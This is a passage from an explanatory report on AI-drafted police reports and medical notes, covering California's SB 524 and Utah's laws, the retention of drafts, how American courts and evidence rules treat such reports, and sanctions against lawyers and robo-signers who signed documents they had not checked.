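Vendors may not share, sell or use the information that police give them, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. However, they may access AI-processed data for troubleshooting, bias mitigation, accuracy improvement or "system refinement". The last phrase is broad enough that a vendor might argue it covers training the next version of the product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the limits partly because it feared companies could use body-camera data to train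 facial recognition.

The first versions of the bill would have preserved much more. The February and March texts of *California Senate Bill SB524* (California Legislature, 2025) required keeping every draft, every change made by the person preparing the report, and a log of who made changes. By July, the bill required keeping only the first draft, although the committee's proposed wording still included the log. The enacted law does not require the log. The state's main police officers' association had objected to the cost of keeping all drafts and an audit trail.

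Some agencies may not know about these cuts. In November 2025, the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore told its public-sector clients that SB 524 required them to keep all drafts and record who made edits. A department that followed this advice would do more than the law requires, but Draft One's retention feature wouldn't give it the intermediate versions.

In the shop example, the law preserves both columns but not the name of whoever removed the man's claim to have paid, who could have been the officer or a supervisor. Words the officer typed beforehand can also appear in the AI's draft, and words added later may not be the officer's. EFF was therefore too optimistic when it welcomed the law as a way for judges and defence lawyers to see readily which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote.

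The law may also not cover tools that work only from typed facts, because its definition applies to systems that draft narratives from camera footage or an officer's dictation. The police association had complained that a broad definition could include spell-checkers. Under this narrower reading, officers would at least not have to label a report because software corrected its punctuation.

### Utah and other states

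The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came before California's law and has been in force since May 7, 2025. It requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author read and reviewed the record for accuracy, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a draft or an audit trail. It applies to any generative AI, so it would cover tools that draft reports from facts an officer types in, which California's law may not. It also applies to law enforcement records other than reports.

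| Part of the history | California SB 524 | Utah's 2025 law | Draft One with retention on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recording | Must identify it | Not required | Log identifies it |
| Officer's notes to the software | Not required | Not required | Text not kept |
| Transcript | Not required | Not required | Available with the recording |
| Model and version | Program name only | Only that AI generated content | Version not among the listed log details |
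| First draft | Must keep it | Not required | Saved |
| Later edits and who made them | Not required | Not required | Edited versions not saved |
| Attestation | Review and truth | Review | Full wording logged |

The Utah Legislature's proposed *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish their safeguard settings for planted errors, minimum editing, AI acknowledgements and limits on types of crime. Agencies would have had to disclose whether they required each safeguard, didn't use it or let employees turn it off. Residents could then have learned about disabled safeguards from a website instead of a records request.

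The bill passed the Senate 28–0 but died in the House on March 6, 2026, when members struck its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). It wouldn't have required agencies to save drafts, and it expressly allowed the use of evidence from agencies that broke its rules.

At the end of 2025, EFF expected many more states to regulate or ban AI-written reports in the coming year. Progress looks slower. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (July 2026) reviewed laws in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and identified only California's as focused on evidence in police reports. A state bill summarised by BillTrack50 would require agencies to keep the initial draft and to tell the person under investigation, or their lawyer, how police used AI. This notice would help defendants who don't know there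 is a draft they could request.

### Are California's police complying?

There is very little public evidence either way. In October 2025, the public radio station KVPR (2025) reported that departments were preparing for the law and that Fresno's police were using Draft One. San Diego's police had a policy against AI-produced reports earlier in 2026. But *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the department asked companies for information about such tools on July 31, and estimated that a contract would be worth between $500,000 and $3 million.

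The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, had told legislators that Draft One could already do everything the bill required if agencies adjusted its settings. EFF pointed out in July 2025 that the product kept no drafts and so couldn't comply. The sponsor's claim became roughly true only after Axon added the retention feature.

A department can still easily forget to change a setting. If it started 2026 with draft retention off, it has probably lost the first draft of every AI-drafted report it filed before somebody noticed, because the software can't recover text it never stored.

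Draft One's audit trail records when an administrator changes the retention settings, so outsiders could use one log entry, without seeing any police reports, to check whether a department turned retention on in time. EFF obtained a screenshot of the Draft One settings in Campbell, California, in 2025, although some other agencies refused similar requests. The drafts will be harder to get because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, so they will mostly reach people involved in a case.

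SB 524 sets no penalty for agencies that lose a draft, so the courts would decide any consequences in a prosecution. *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, quotes Kate Chatfield, executive director of the bill's sponsor, as saying that judges, juries, lawyers and defendants deserve to know who wrote a police report. For now, their ability to find out depends on each department using the right setting.

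### Medical recordings and drafts

Hospitals are often better than police departments at keeping drafts, but some ambient scribes never store the audio. Without it, a researcher can see that a clinician changed a dose in the draft but not which dose the clinician told the patient.

No single American rule sets how long a hospital must keep all this material. Medicare's conditions require hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, but they don't mention ambient recordings, transcripts or AI drafts. What a hospital keeps depends largely on its own policies, its vendor contract and state law. Two clinics that use the same AI scribe could keep very different evidence of the same kind of visit.

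Federal health privacy rules require providers to log activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The logs typically show who opened, changed or signed a note, and when. If a doctor signed a note four seconds after opening it, that would be good evidence that the doctor didn't read it then. A ten-minute gap would be much weaker evidence that the doctor did read it, since the doctor could have been on the phone. And if the doctor edited the draft in the AI scribe's own app before copying it over, the hospital's system would record only the edited text, not the original draft or the doctor's changes.

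Privacy is a strong reason to delete medical audio. A patient may mention a partner's drug use or a child's illness, which has no place in the patient's record. A recording can also capture a second patient's details, as in the chemotherapy case at Irvine. Patients may hold back if they expect the hospital to keep the recordings for years. Police departments usually record an encounter whether or not they use AI, but a clinic that uses a scribe records mainly to write the note, so it has less reason to keep the audio afterwards.

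But deleting the recordings can also hurt the patient. The patient in the pine-needles case could dispute the note, but without the audio or transcript nobody could show where the claim of drug use came from. The clinician might not remember the remark, and the next clinician would have to decide whether to believe the signed record or the patient.

A sensible compromise would be to delete the audio after a few weeks and keep the first draft longer. That would give patients time to read their notes and hospitals time to audit a sample. The draft contains far less private conversation than the recording, and it would still show whether the clinician or the software introduced an error. Hospitals would need to keep the draft out of the ordinary chart, or a later clinician could mistake a deleted false diagnosis for a real one.

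### When review removes the label

California treats AI-written messages to patients differently from police reports. Under AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. They can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

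An AI-drafted police report keeps its AI label after an officer reviews and signs it, but a patient message loses its label once a doctor has reviewed it. The medical rule is defensible because a patient mainly wants to know whether a qualified person stands behind the advice, and a label on every reviewed message could put people off sound advice. Exempting reviewed messages also gives busy clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts.

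The weakness of AB 3030 is that the patient has to trust a review that may have achieved little. Under the law, the doctors who missed most of the flawed replies in the message experiment could have sent those replies without a disclaimer. The clinic doesn't have to keep the draft or any proof of the review. A patient who receives an unlabelled message with the wrong dose can't tell whether a doctor wrote it, a doctor approved the software's text, or the clinic forgot the disclaimer.

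## How do courts treat a report that AI drafted?

So far, American courts seem to treat an AI-drafted police report like any other police report. Very few published decisions discuss AI drafting, and the best-known judicial comment on it is a two-sentence footnote from November 2025. Lawyers therefore have to work out how established rules apply to these reports. The federal rules are the usual model, though state rules differ in places.

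Most defendants plead guilty before any judge applies the rules of evidence to the report. Suppose American police arrest a man for carrying a hidden gun, and the officer signs an AI-drafted report containing the false sentence from the Australian test: "She told me that he had previously made threats against her life." In the footage, the woman says there were no threats.

### Charging, bail and the guilty plea

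The prosecutor reads the report first and can rely on any part of it when choosing charges. The prosecutor might add a charge of making threats because of the sentence. If police arrested the man without a warrant, a judge generally must decide within 48 hours whether they had probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing he committed a crime. The judge can decide from written statements alone, without hearing from the defence. The rules of evidence don't apply at federal bail hearings, and an alleged threat to a particular woman's life is a strong reason to keep someone in jail.

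Then the prosecutor offers a plea deal. By pleading guilty, a defendant usually gives up the right to challenge how police obtained the evidence. The judge must still find a factual basis for the plea, but in California, for example, the defence lawyer can agree that the police report provides one. The sentence the AI wrote would then help support a conviction even though nobody had testified that it was true.

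Under Brady v. Maryland (1963), prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. But in United States v. Ruiz (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require them to hand over impeachment evidence, which undermines a witness's credibility, before a guilty plea. A first draft full of errors that the officer failed to correct would often be impeachment evidence. The footage bears directly on whether the man made threats, and courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose such evidence before a plea. Many states require more disclosure than the Constitution does.

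Criminal Legal News advises defence lawyers to treat any narrative written or edited with AI as "presumptively unreliable" until they trace every fact to its source. This check would expose a false sentence, but a public defender with 80 open cases and an hour of footage in each would need two full working weeks just to watch it all.

### A false sentence in a search warrant

Now suppose police want to search the man's home for more weapons. A detective copies the sentence about threats into an affidavit, a sworn statement, and a judge issues the warrant. Courts presume that such an affidavit is valid. Franks v. Delaware (1978) lets the defence challenge it, but only in stages:

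1. The defence must make a substantial preliminary showing that the affidavit contains a false statement, and that an officer made it knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.
2. The judge removes the statement and considers whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. If it does, the challenge fails.
3. Otherwise, the judge holds a hearing. If the defence proves its claims there, the warrant is void and the prosecution generally can't use what police found.

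The footage makes it easy to prove that the sentence is false, but proving recklessness is much harder because an honest or merely careless mistake isn't enough. Many courts ask whether the officer seriously doubted the statement or had obvious reasons to doubt it, and a plausible sentence in a tidy draft gives the officer no such reason. An officer who barely reads the draft will also notice fewer warning signs than a careful one, so carelessness could make the warrant easier to defend.

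The defence's best reply would rely on what the officer knew about the tool. If the department's training warned that the software attributes words to the wrong person, and the recording was easy to open, the officer had a reason to check an accusation this serious. The attestation could also help the defence, because an officer who attested to reviewing the report in detail but never opened it knew the attestation was false. That doesn't prove recklessness about the threats, but it makes trust in the software a less sympathetic excuse.

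The detective may have copied the sentence in good faith, but the patrol officer's state of mind matters too. The Supreme Court noted in Franks that police can't protect one officer's deliberate lie by passing it through a colleague who doesn't know it is false. Franks doesn't cover false statements by private informants, but a prosecutor who compared the software to an informant who made an honest mistake would have a weak argument, because the officer chose to use the software and signed its words in the first person.

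Even proving recklessness may not void the warrant. If a neighbour had seen the man carry several rifles indoors, the affidavit could support the search without any mention of threats.

### The suppression hearing

At a suppression hearing, a judge decides whether police obtained evidence lawfully. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 104(a), the judge isn't bound by most evidence rules there, and so can consider a police report that the jury would not see.

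Small errors can decide these hearings. In *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a brief for elected prosecutors, Green (2025) describes a car owner who refuses a search while a passenger urges the owner to allow it. If the draft attributes the passenger's words to the owner, the judge may wrongly conclude that the owner consented. An error can also hurt the prosecution. In another of Green's examples, an officer sees contraband on top of a glove compartment, but the draft places it inside, and the judge rules a lawful search unlawful.

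Andrew Ferguson, the law professor whose article introduced the term "generative suspicion", is particularly concerned about timing. According to Mary Fan's review in the online journal Jotwell, he argues that the software's wording can obscure the order of events, and that details it predicts could hide a lack of probable cause. Suppose an officer opens a car door and then says, "I smell cannabis." A draft that reads "I smelled cannabis and opened the door" makes the smell appear to be the reason for the search. An officer who is later unsure of the order may honestly adopt the more helpful version.

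If the defence contests the search, the officer usually testifies, and the defence lawyer can play the footage. The footage is a good check when the disputed fact is audible or visible, but it is less useful for establishing whether the officer noticed a smell before opening the door.

### Why the jury rarely sees the report

Prosecutors can't normally give the jury a police report instead of calling the officer, whether the officer or an AI system wrote the first draft. The report is hearsay, which means a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the jury can't watch the person who made the statement answer questions about it. Rule 803(8) makes one of many exceptions for public records, but in criminal cases that exception leaves out matters "observed by law-enforcement personnel".

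The sentence about threats contains a second layer of hearsay because it reports what the woman said. Even if the court admitted the report, the prosecutor would need another hearsay exception before the jury could treat her alleged words as evidence of the threats.

In a civil case, such as a lawsuit over a car crash, either side can offer the officer's recorded observations under the public-records exception, and the other can object that the circumstances make the report untrustworthy. Proof that the officer filed an AI draft without checking it would be a good basis for that objection.

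The Sixth Amendment also gives a criminal defendant the right to confront opposing witnesses. Under Crawford v. Washington (2004), prosecutors can't use an absent person's "testimonial" statement, such as an accusation made to police for use in a prosecution, unless that person is unavailable and the defence had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. In Bullcoming v. New Mexico (2011), the Supreme Court held that a colleague couldn't stand in for the analyst who had signed a blood-alcohol report. A sergeant who only approved an AI-drafted report presumably couldn't stand in for the officer who signed it.

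If the officer testifies, the defendant has probably had the confrontation the Constitution guarantees, even about a sentence the officer doesn't remember. In United States v. Owens (1988), an assault victim had identified his attacker while in hospital but could no longer remember seeing him. The Court held that the chance to question the victim was enough.

Stanley argues that defendants also need to know how the software produced the evidence against them, including the vendor's hidden instructions to the model. Stanley expects that lawyers may call OpenAI's computer scientists as witnesses in a murder trial. Courts have generally held that a machine isn't a witness, so a demand to cross-examine the model would probably fail. A request for the vendor's instructions or error rates has a better chance if the defence can show that they matter to a disputed sentence in the report.

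### How the officer adopts the AI's words

Several rules depend on whether a person adopted a statement, which means approving another's words as their own. Signing an AI draft is an ordinary way to adopt it, but the rules differ on whether a signature is enough or the signer must also have known that the words were true.

Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, has the strictest requirements. Suppose the officer remembers the arrest at trial but not the conversation with the woman. The prosecutor can ask to have the relevant part of the report read to the jury if the officer once knew about the conversation but no longer remembers it well enough to testify fully. The officer must also have "made or adopted" the report while the memory was fresh, and the report must accurately reflect what the officer knew. In United States v. Sawyer (1979), a federal appeals court allowed this for a government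 agent's memo despite the limit on police records, because the agent was in court to answer questions.

The words "or adopted" mean that the officer needn't have written the report. An officer should meet the rule by checking the draft that evening, while the memory was fresh, then correcting and signing it. Signing it unread shouldn't be enough, because nobody could honestly testify that the draft reflected the officer's knowledge at the time.

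A careful reading may not be enough either. In the earlier white van example, the officer never took in the neighbour's remark, so the sentence reporting it doesn't record anything the officer knew from the scene. If the officer learned of the remark only by playing the footage, the prosecutor should offer the footage instead.

Prosecutors more often avoid the problem by using the report to refresh the officer's memory. The officer reads the report, puts it aside and testifies from memory, so the testimony is the evidence. Almost anything can be used this way, including a document the witness neither wrote nor adopted. Whether the officer reviewed the draft before signing is therefore legally irrelevant, even though a false sentence can change what a reader remembers. Rule 612 lets the defence inspect a document the witness used on the stand and ask questions about it. If the officer read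 the document before testifying, the defence gets the same access only if the judge decides that fairness requires it.

The Jencks Act requires federal prosecutors, once their witness has testified, to give the defence any earlier statement by that witness on the same subject. This includes a written statement that the witness made and "signed or otherwise adopted or approved". A signed AI-drafted report should qualify. If the officer changed the draft before signing, the unedited version probably wouldn't qualify, since the officer never approved it. California's law on police reports similarly provides that the draft isn't the officer's statement. The officer's own words on body camera audio could still qualify as a recorded statement.

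Defence lawyers also use reports to challenge an officer's testimony. If the officer testifies that the woman reported no threats, the lawyer can point to the sentence in the signed report that says she did. Replying that the AI wrote it would be a poor answer, because the officer adopted the sentence by signing.

In a civil lawsuit against the officer, Rule 801(d)(2) lets the other side use statements that the officer made or adopted, whether or not the officer had personal knowledge of the facts. The man could therefore use the report against the officer even if the officer had signed it without reading it.

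| Use of the signed report | What the rule requires | If the officer signed without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it to the jury, Rule 803(5) | Made or adopted while memory was fresh; reflects the officer's knowledge | Should not be allowed |
| Refreshing memory, Rule 612 | The officer then testifies from memory | Still allowed |
| Giving it to the defence, Jencks Act | Signed, adopted or approved | Prosecutors must still hand it over |
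| Using it against the officer in a civil suit, Rule 801(d)(2) | Made or adopted by the officer | Still allowed |

An officer who signs a draft without reading it can be cross-examined about it, but the signature doesn't give the prosecutor a proper basis for having the report read to the jury. The judge will often have only the officer's word that a review took place. In an article that FlaglerLive republished, Ferguson asks how a lawyer is supposed to cross-examine an AI-generated document. The lawyer can at least cross-examine the person who signed it, and could usefully ask which parts of the recording the officer played, what the officer typed before generating the draft, and how the officer knew that a particular sentence was right. An audit log showing that the officer signed 20 seconds after opening the draft would make some answers hard to believe.

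### Medical notes

Courts admit medical notes much more readily than police reports. Rule 803(6) covers records that an organisation makes as a regular practice, at about the time of the events, from information supplied by someone with knowledge. A records manager can certify these facts in writing, so a note may reach a jury without the doctor testifying. What the patient said needs its own hearsay exception, usually Rule 803(4), which covers statements for medical diagnosis or treatment because patients have a strong reason to tell their doctors the truth, but that doesn't make an ambient scribe more accurate. In the case of the patient who mentioned pine needles, the note's claim of intravenous drug use wasn't something the patient said. The patient's lawyer could use the recording, if the clinic kept it, to argue that the note is untrustworthy.

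### Judge Ellis and the ChatGPT report

Journalists, protesters and clergy in the Chicago area sued the federal government over immigration agents' use of tear gas, pepper balls and other force. US District Judge Sara Ellis (2025), in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, compared the agents' reports with their body-camera footage and found the government's evidence "simply not credible". One agent described protesters as increasingly hostile, but the footage showed them standing there when agents first used force.

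In a footnote, Ellis mentioned a video in which an agent asked ChatGPT to write a report narrative from a brief sentence and several images. Ellis wrote that, to the extent agents use ChatGPT for use-of-force reports, this undermines their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

The footnote is narrower than some accounts suggest. Ellis didn't find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error or that agents used it often, and didn't exclude any report because AI had drafted it. The finding on credibility rested mainly on the conflict between the reports and the footage, which would have been just as damaging if the agents had written the reports themselves.

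On March 5, 2026, a divided federal appeals court threw out Ellis's injunction restricting the agents' use of force, calling it "overbroad" and noting that the underlying case had been dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026). The footnote was never binding on other judges, and it now carries even less weight. But a defence lawyer can use the same method with any AI-drafted report that conflicts with the video.

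The agent's request was also riskier than ordinary use of Draft One, which starts from a transcript. Ian Adams, who studied Draft One in Manchester, called the request "the worst of all worlds" in an interview for *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025). Courts judge force by whether it was reasonable from the perspective of an officer at the scene, so they need to know what that officer perceived. One sentence and a few pictures couldn't supply this, and ChatGPT could easily have filled the gaps with what usually happens.

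### When the first draft is gone

In the earlier shop-theft example, someone deleted the sentence "The man told me that he had paid for it" from the AI's draft. If the software didn't save that draft, the defence might argue that police had destroyed evidence. Two Supreme Court cases make this argument hard to win.

In California v. Trombetta (1984), police hadn't kept breath samples from suspected drunk drivers. The Court held that the Constitution requires police to preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before they destroyed it and the defendant can't reasonably get comparable evidence elsewhere. Anyone who read the deleted sentence could see it might help the man, but if the footage still exists, it is comparable and probably better evidence of what he said.

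The footage can't always replace the draft, which a lawyer might need to show that the software often misattributes words or that the officer removed something inconvenient. If the draft is missing, it is only "potentially useful" evidence, because nobody knows what it would have shown. Under Arizona v. Youngblood (1988), its loss violates the Constitution only if police acted in bad faith.

Axon's statement that it avoided storing drafts to prevent "disclosure headaches" probably wouldn't be enough to prove bad faith, even though it sounds like it. A court would look at what police knew about the evidence in the particular case, and software that discards every draft doesn't show that an officer knew a specific draft would help the defendant. In Killian v. United States (1961), the Supreme Court also accepted that agents could destroy their notes in good faith after using them to prepare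 a report, and prosecutors would compare AI drafts to those notes.

The argument has become somewhat stronger since Axon added a setting to keep drafts. A department that leaves the setting off after a defence lawyer asks for drafts has more clearly chosen not to keep them than one whose software couldn't save them. In California, the department would also be breaking state law, though a court could still decide that somebody had simply forgotten to change the setting.

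In Youngblood, police had failed to refrigerate clothing from a sexual assault, which limited the tests that could be done on it, but the Court upheld Larry Youngblood's conviction. Better DNA testing cleared him in 2000. Some states, including Connecticut and Massachusetts, don't always require bad faith under their own constitutions. Their judges can consider how important the lost evidence was and choose a milder remedy than dismissal, such as telling jurors that they may hold the loss against the prosecution.

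### Would proposed Rule 707 help?

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold some AI output to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. It targets cases where a party offers the output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works.

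The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

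In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It rewrote the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. The new text would also require an expert, in most cases, to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed.

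Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 isn't in force and looks unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules. As of May 2026, the rule was more than three years from taking effect even if the committee revived it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

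The rule's revised text would apply to few AI-drafted police reports, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. It wouldn't cover a sentence like "she told me about earlier threats," because a person who said that in court would be giving ordinary testimony about a conversation. It could cover a software estimate of a car's speed from skid marks, because a human would normally need expertise to make one. An officer's signature shouldn't change this, since the rule is meant to stop people from presenting a machine's expert opinion through a witness who can't explain it.

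The committee's draft note would still help a judge decide whether to trust an AI-drafted report in a civil case. It suggests considering what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

Law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), he argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The current hearsay rule covers only statements by people, so it applies to a report that an officer has signed but arguably not to the AI's unsigned draft, even though nobody has vouched for the draft. Bellin's proposal would extend the rule to both. It would do less about a false sentence that an officer had already adopted, because the existing rule already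 treats that sentence as a person's statement.

### Does the officer's testimony solve the problem?

The main argument for accepting AI-drafted reports is that the officer, who was there, can testify and face questions. Axon's default acknowledgement, which includes a promise to testify, reflects this view, and Boulder's prosecutors praised the drafts. Police reports were also formulaic long before AI. Fan notes that officers often reused standard language and changed little more than the names and dates, so a signed AI draft based on the actual conversation may be more specific than the report it replaces.

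This argument works best at a trial with good footage and an officer who checked the draft. It is much weaker for a defendant who pleads guilty after reading a false report, because the officer never testifies. Testimony also adds little if the officer no longer remembers the event and prepared by rereading the AI's version.

Ferguson's objection concerns accountability as well as accuracy. AI can do much of the writing if a report is only a tool for moving a case forward, but the officer's own work matters if the report is also a way to hold police accountable. Having to write down a reason for a search reminds officers of the limits on their power. Ferguson also argues that paperwork discourages unnecessary arrests, so making reports easier to write could lead to more of them. That effect is plausible but untested, and the Manchester trial gives some reason to doubt it because it found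 no clear time saving.

The ACLU opposes AI-drafted police reports altogether. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, became the first in the country to announce that it wouldn't accept them, according to Green. Its policy requires officers to produce their reports entirely by themselves, though the office hopes to accept AI-assisted reports once the technology improves.

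King County's reasoning is partly about protecting officers. The office warned that an officer who swears to the report that mentioned an absent colleague would have no way to establish that the error was "an error of oversight, and not an intentional falsehood". The office might then have to put the officer on its Brady list of witnesses with credibility problems and disclose the error in later cases. A saved first draft would help because it could show that the software introduced the false detail, though it would also show that the officer failed to remove it.

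A ban is hard to enforce. Experienced supervisors in Adams's study couldn't identify AI-assisted reports, and prosecutors may do no better. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reports that the city's police watchdog investigated a complaint in August 2024 that a sergeant had used ChatGPT and Grammarly, a writing assistant, for internal reports. The department had no AI policy of its own. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, the chief prosecutor told police about similar concerns and relied on their assurances that they wouldn't use AI for these reports.

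Prosecutors who accept AI drafts could require police to send the footage and the first draft with each report, and could give both to the defence before offering a plea deal. In the gun case, the man's lawyer could then hear the woman deny the threats while her answer could still affect the charges.

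## Who answers when a signed record is wrong?

### Foreclosure affidavits nobody read

The largest American scandal over signing unread documents happened before AI could draft them. In June 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the mortgage company GMAC, testified in a Maine case that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. At 10,000 a month, he would have had about one minute of working time for each. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, neither Stephan nor his team verified the information in the affidavits.

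Lenders used these sworn statements to take people's homes, often without a trial. Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed documents for Chase, testified that she lacked personal knowledge of their contents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". The practice became known as robo-signing, which the Congressional Research Service describes as having a few people sign large numbers of affidavits and other legal documents.

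It came out through ordinary lawsuits. Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer for a Maine homeowner, asked Stephan under oath what he did before signing. The judge then reversed an earlier ruling against the homeowner. In the order, quoted on the blog Musings of a Passing Stranger (2010), the judge noted that Stephan had given similar testimony in Florida six months before. A Florida court had also imposed a sanction over GMAC's affidavits in 2006, and GMAC had promised to change its procedures.

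That sanction was probably too small to matter. If a careful check took 15 minutes, 10,000 documents a month would have needed about 15 full-time readers. Liddell and Liddell recount that GMAC's parent company, Ally, acted only after the 2010 testimony, when it halted evictions in 23 states.

In February 2012, Ally and four other large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for existing borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. About $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes, roughly $1,480 each. The companies also had to make sure signers personally reviewed the records, and they couldn't pay staff in ways that encouraged rushing.

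Few individuals faced penalties. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, received a five-year federal prison sentence in 2013 for a scheme in which staff forged signatures on more than a million documents. No prosecutor seems to have charged Stephan. The companies that had set the pace of signing paid, but only after a penalty large enough to make reading the documents cheaper than signing them unread.

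### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have punished lawyers far more often than any other group for signing AI drafts they hadn't checked. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found, or implied, that someone relied on AI-invented material. The database held 2,334 cases in November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers above 800.

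The company behind Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which sells legal software, read the orders in 19 American matters. The financial penalties ranged from $2,000 to $110,204, and 13 of the 19 involved something other than money, such as a suspension or removal from the case. These five cases, four from the tracker and one from Delaware, show how differently courts divide the blame:

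| Case | What went wrong | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, 2025–26 | Three briefs cited 15 invented cases | Two lawyers owed $110,204, mostly the other side's fees; the court also dismissed the claims |
| Lacey v. State Farm, 2025 | One firm built another firm's AI outline into a brief without checking it | The two firms owed $31,100; no individual paid |
| Lnu v. Blanche, 2026 | Unlicensed graduates wrote the arguments and the lawyers didn't check the citations | The lawyers paid $2,500 each and lost the right to practise before the court for six months |
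| Withers v. City of Aberdeen, 2026 | Visiting lawyers used AI; local lawyers hadn't reviewed the filings | The visitors paid $2,500 and $3,500 and can't appear in the district for two years; the local lawyers paid $1,000 each and left the case |
| Leiske v. Kidd, 2026 | A partner left the citation check to junior staff | The partner paid $2,500; the firm paid nothing |

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, but the signature doesn't determine the penalty. In February, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated legal authority had broken Rule 11, then sanctioned four of them in proportion to their roles. In November, a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports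 that the third received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty, while delay, concealment and blaming others often shape the final penalty. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to confess quickly once somebody finds an error than to read the brief beforehand.

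### Have the sanctions worked?

The number of cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, a drop of about a fifth. By late November, the database had only 117 for the fourth quarter. Robert reports that Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline and thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

The longer trend is less encouraging. Vaquill's count of American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 10, 2026. One appeals court wrote in March that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". In Colorado, a lawyer and his firm paid $3,000 in 2025 for a filing full of defective citations and $5,000 in 2026 for another.

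Fines may still have done some good. Lawyers use AI much more than they did. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates used it at work this year, up from 80%. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases has therefore probably fallen faster than the number of such filings. But the software also improved for everyone at once, and nobody has separated the effect of that improvement from the effect of fines.

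A fall in invented cases also doesn't mean that lawyers are reading more. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. A lawyer can sign such a brief without reading it, and a tool that only checks whether each case exists won't catch either error.

### When the firm goes free

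In the Delaware case in the table, Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief containing invented quotations. The day after the defendants pointed them out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In July, the judge, Will, ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why the court shouldn't sanction them (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026). Will wrote that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is "nondelegable", so Rollo couldn't meet it by relying on a paralegal.

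Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes the firm jointly responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Will found such circumstances in this case. The firm had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Rollo, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool, paid the $2,500 himself.

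The result seems fair to both of them, since Rollo knew the rule and could have followed it. It is a less reassuring precedent for other institutions, because the policy and training counted in the firm's favour even though they hadn't prevented the error.

### Experts and judges

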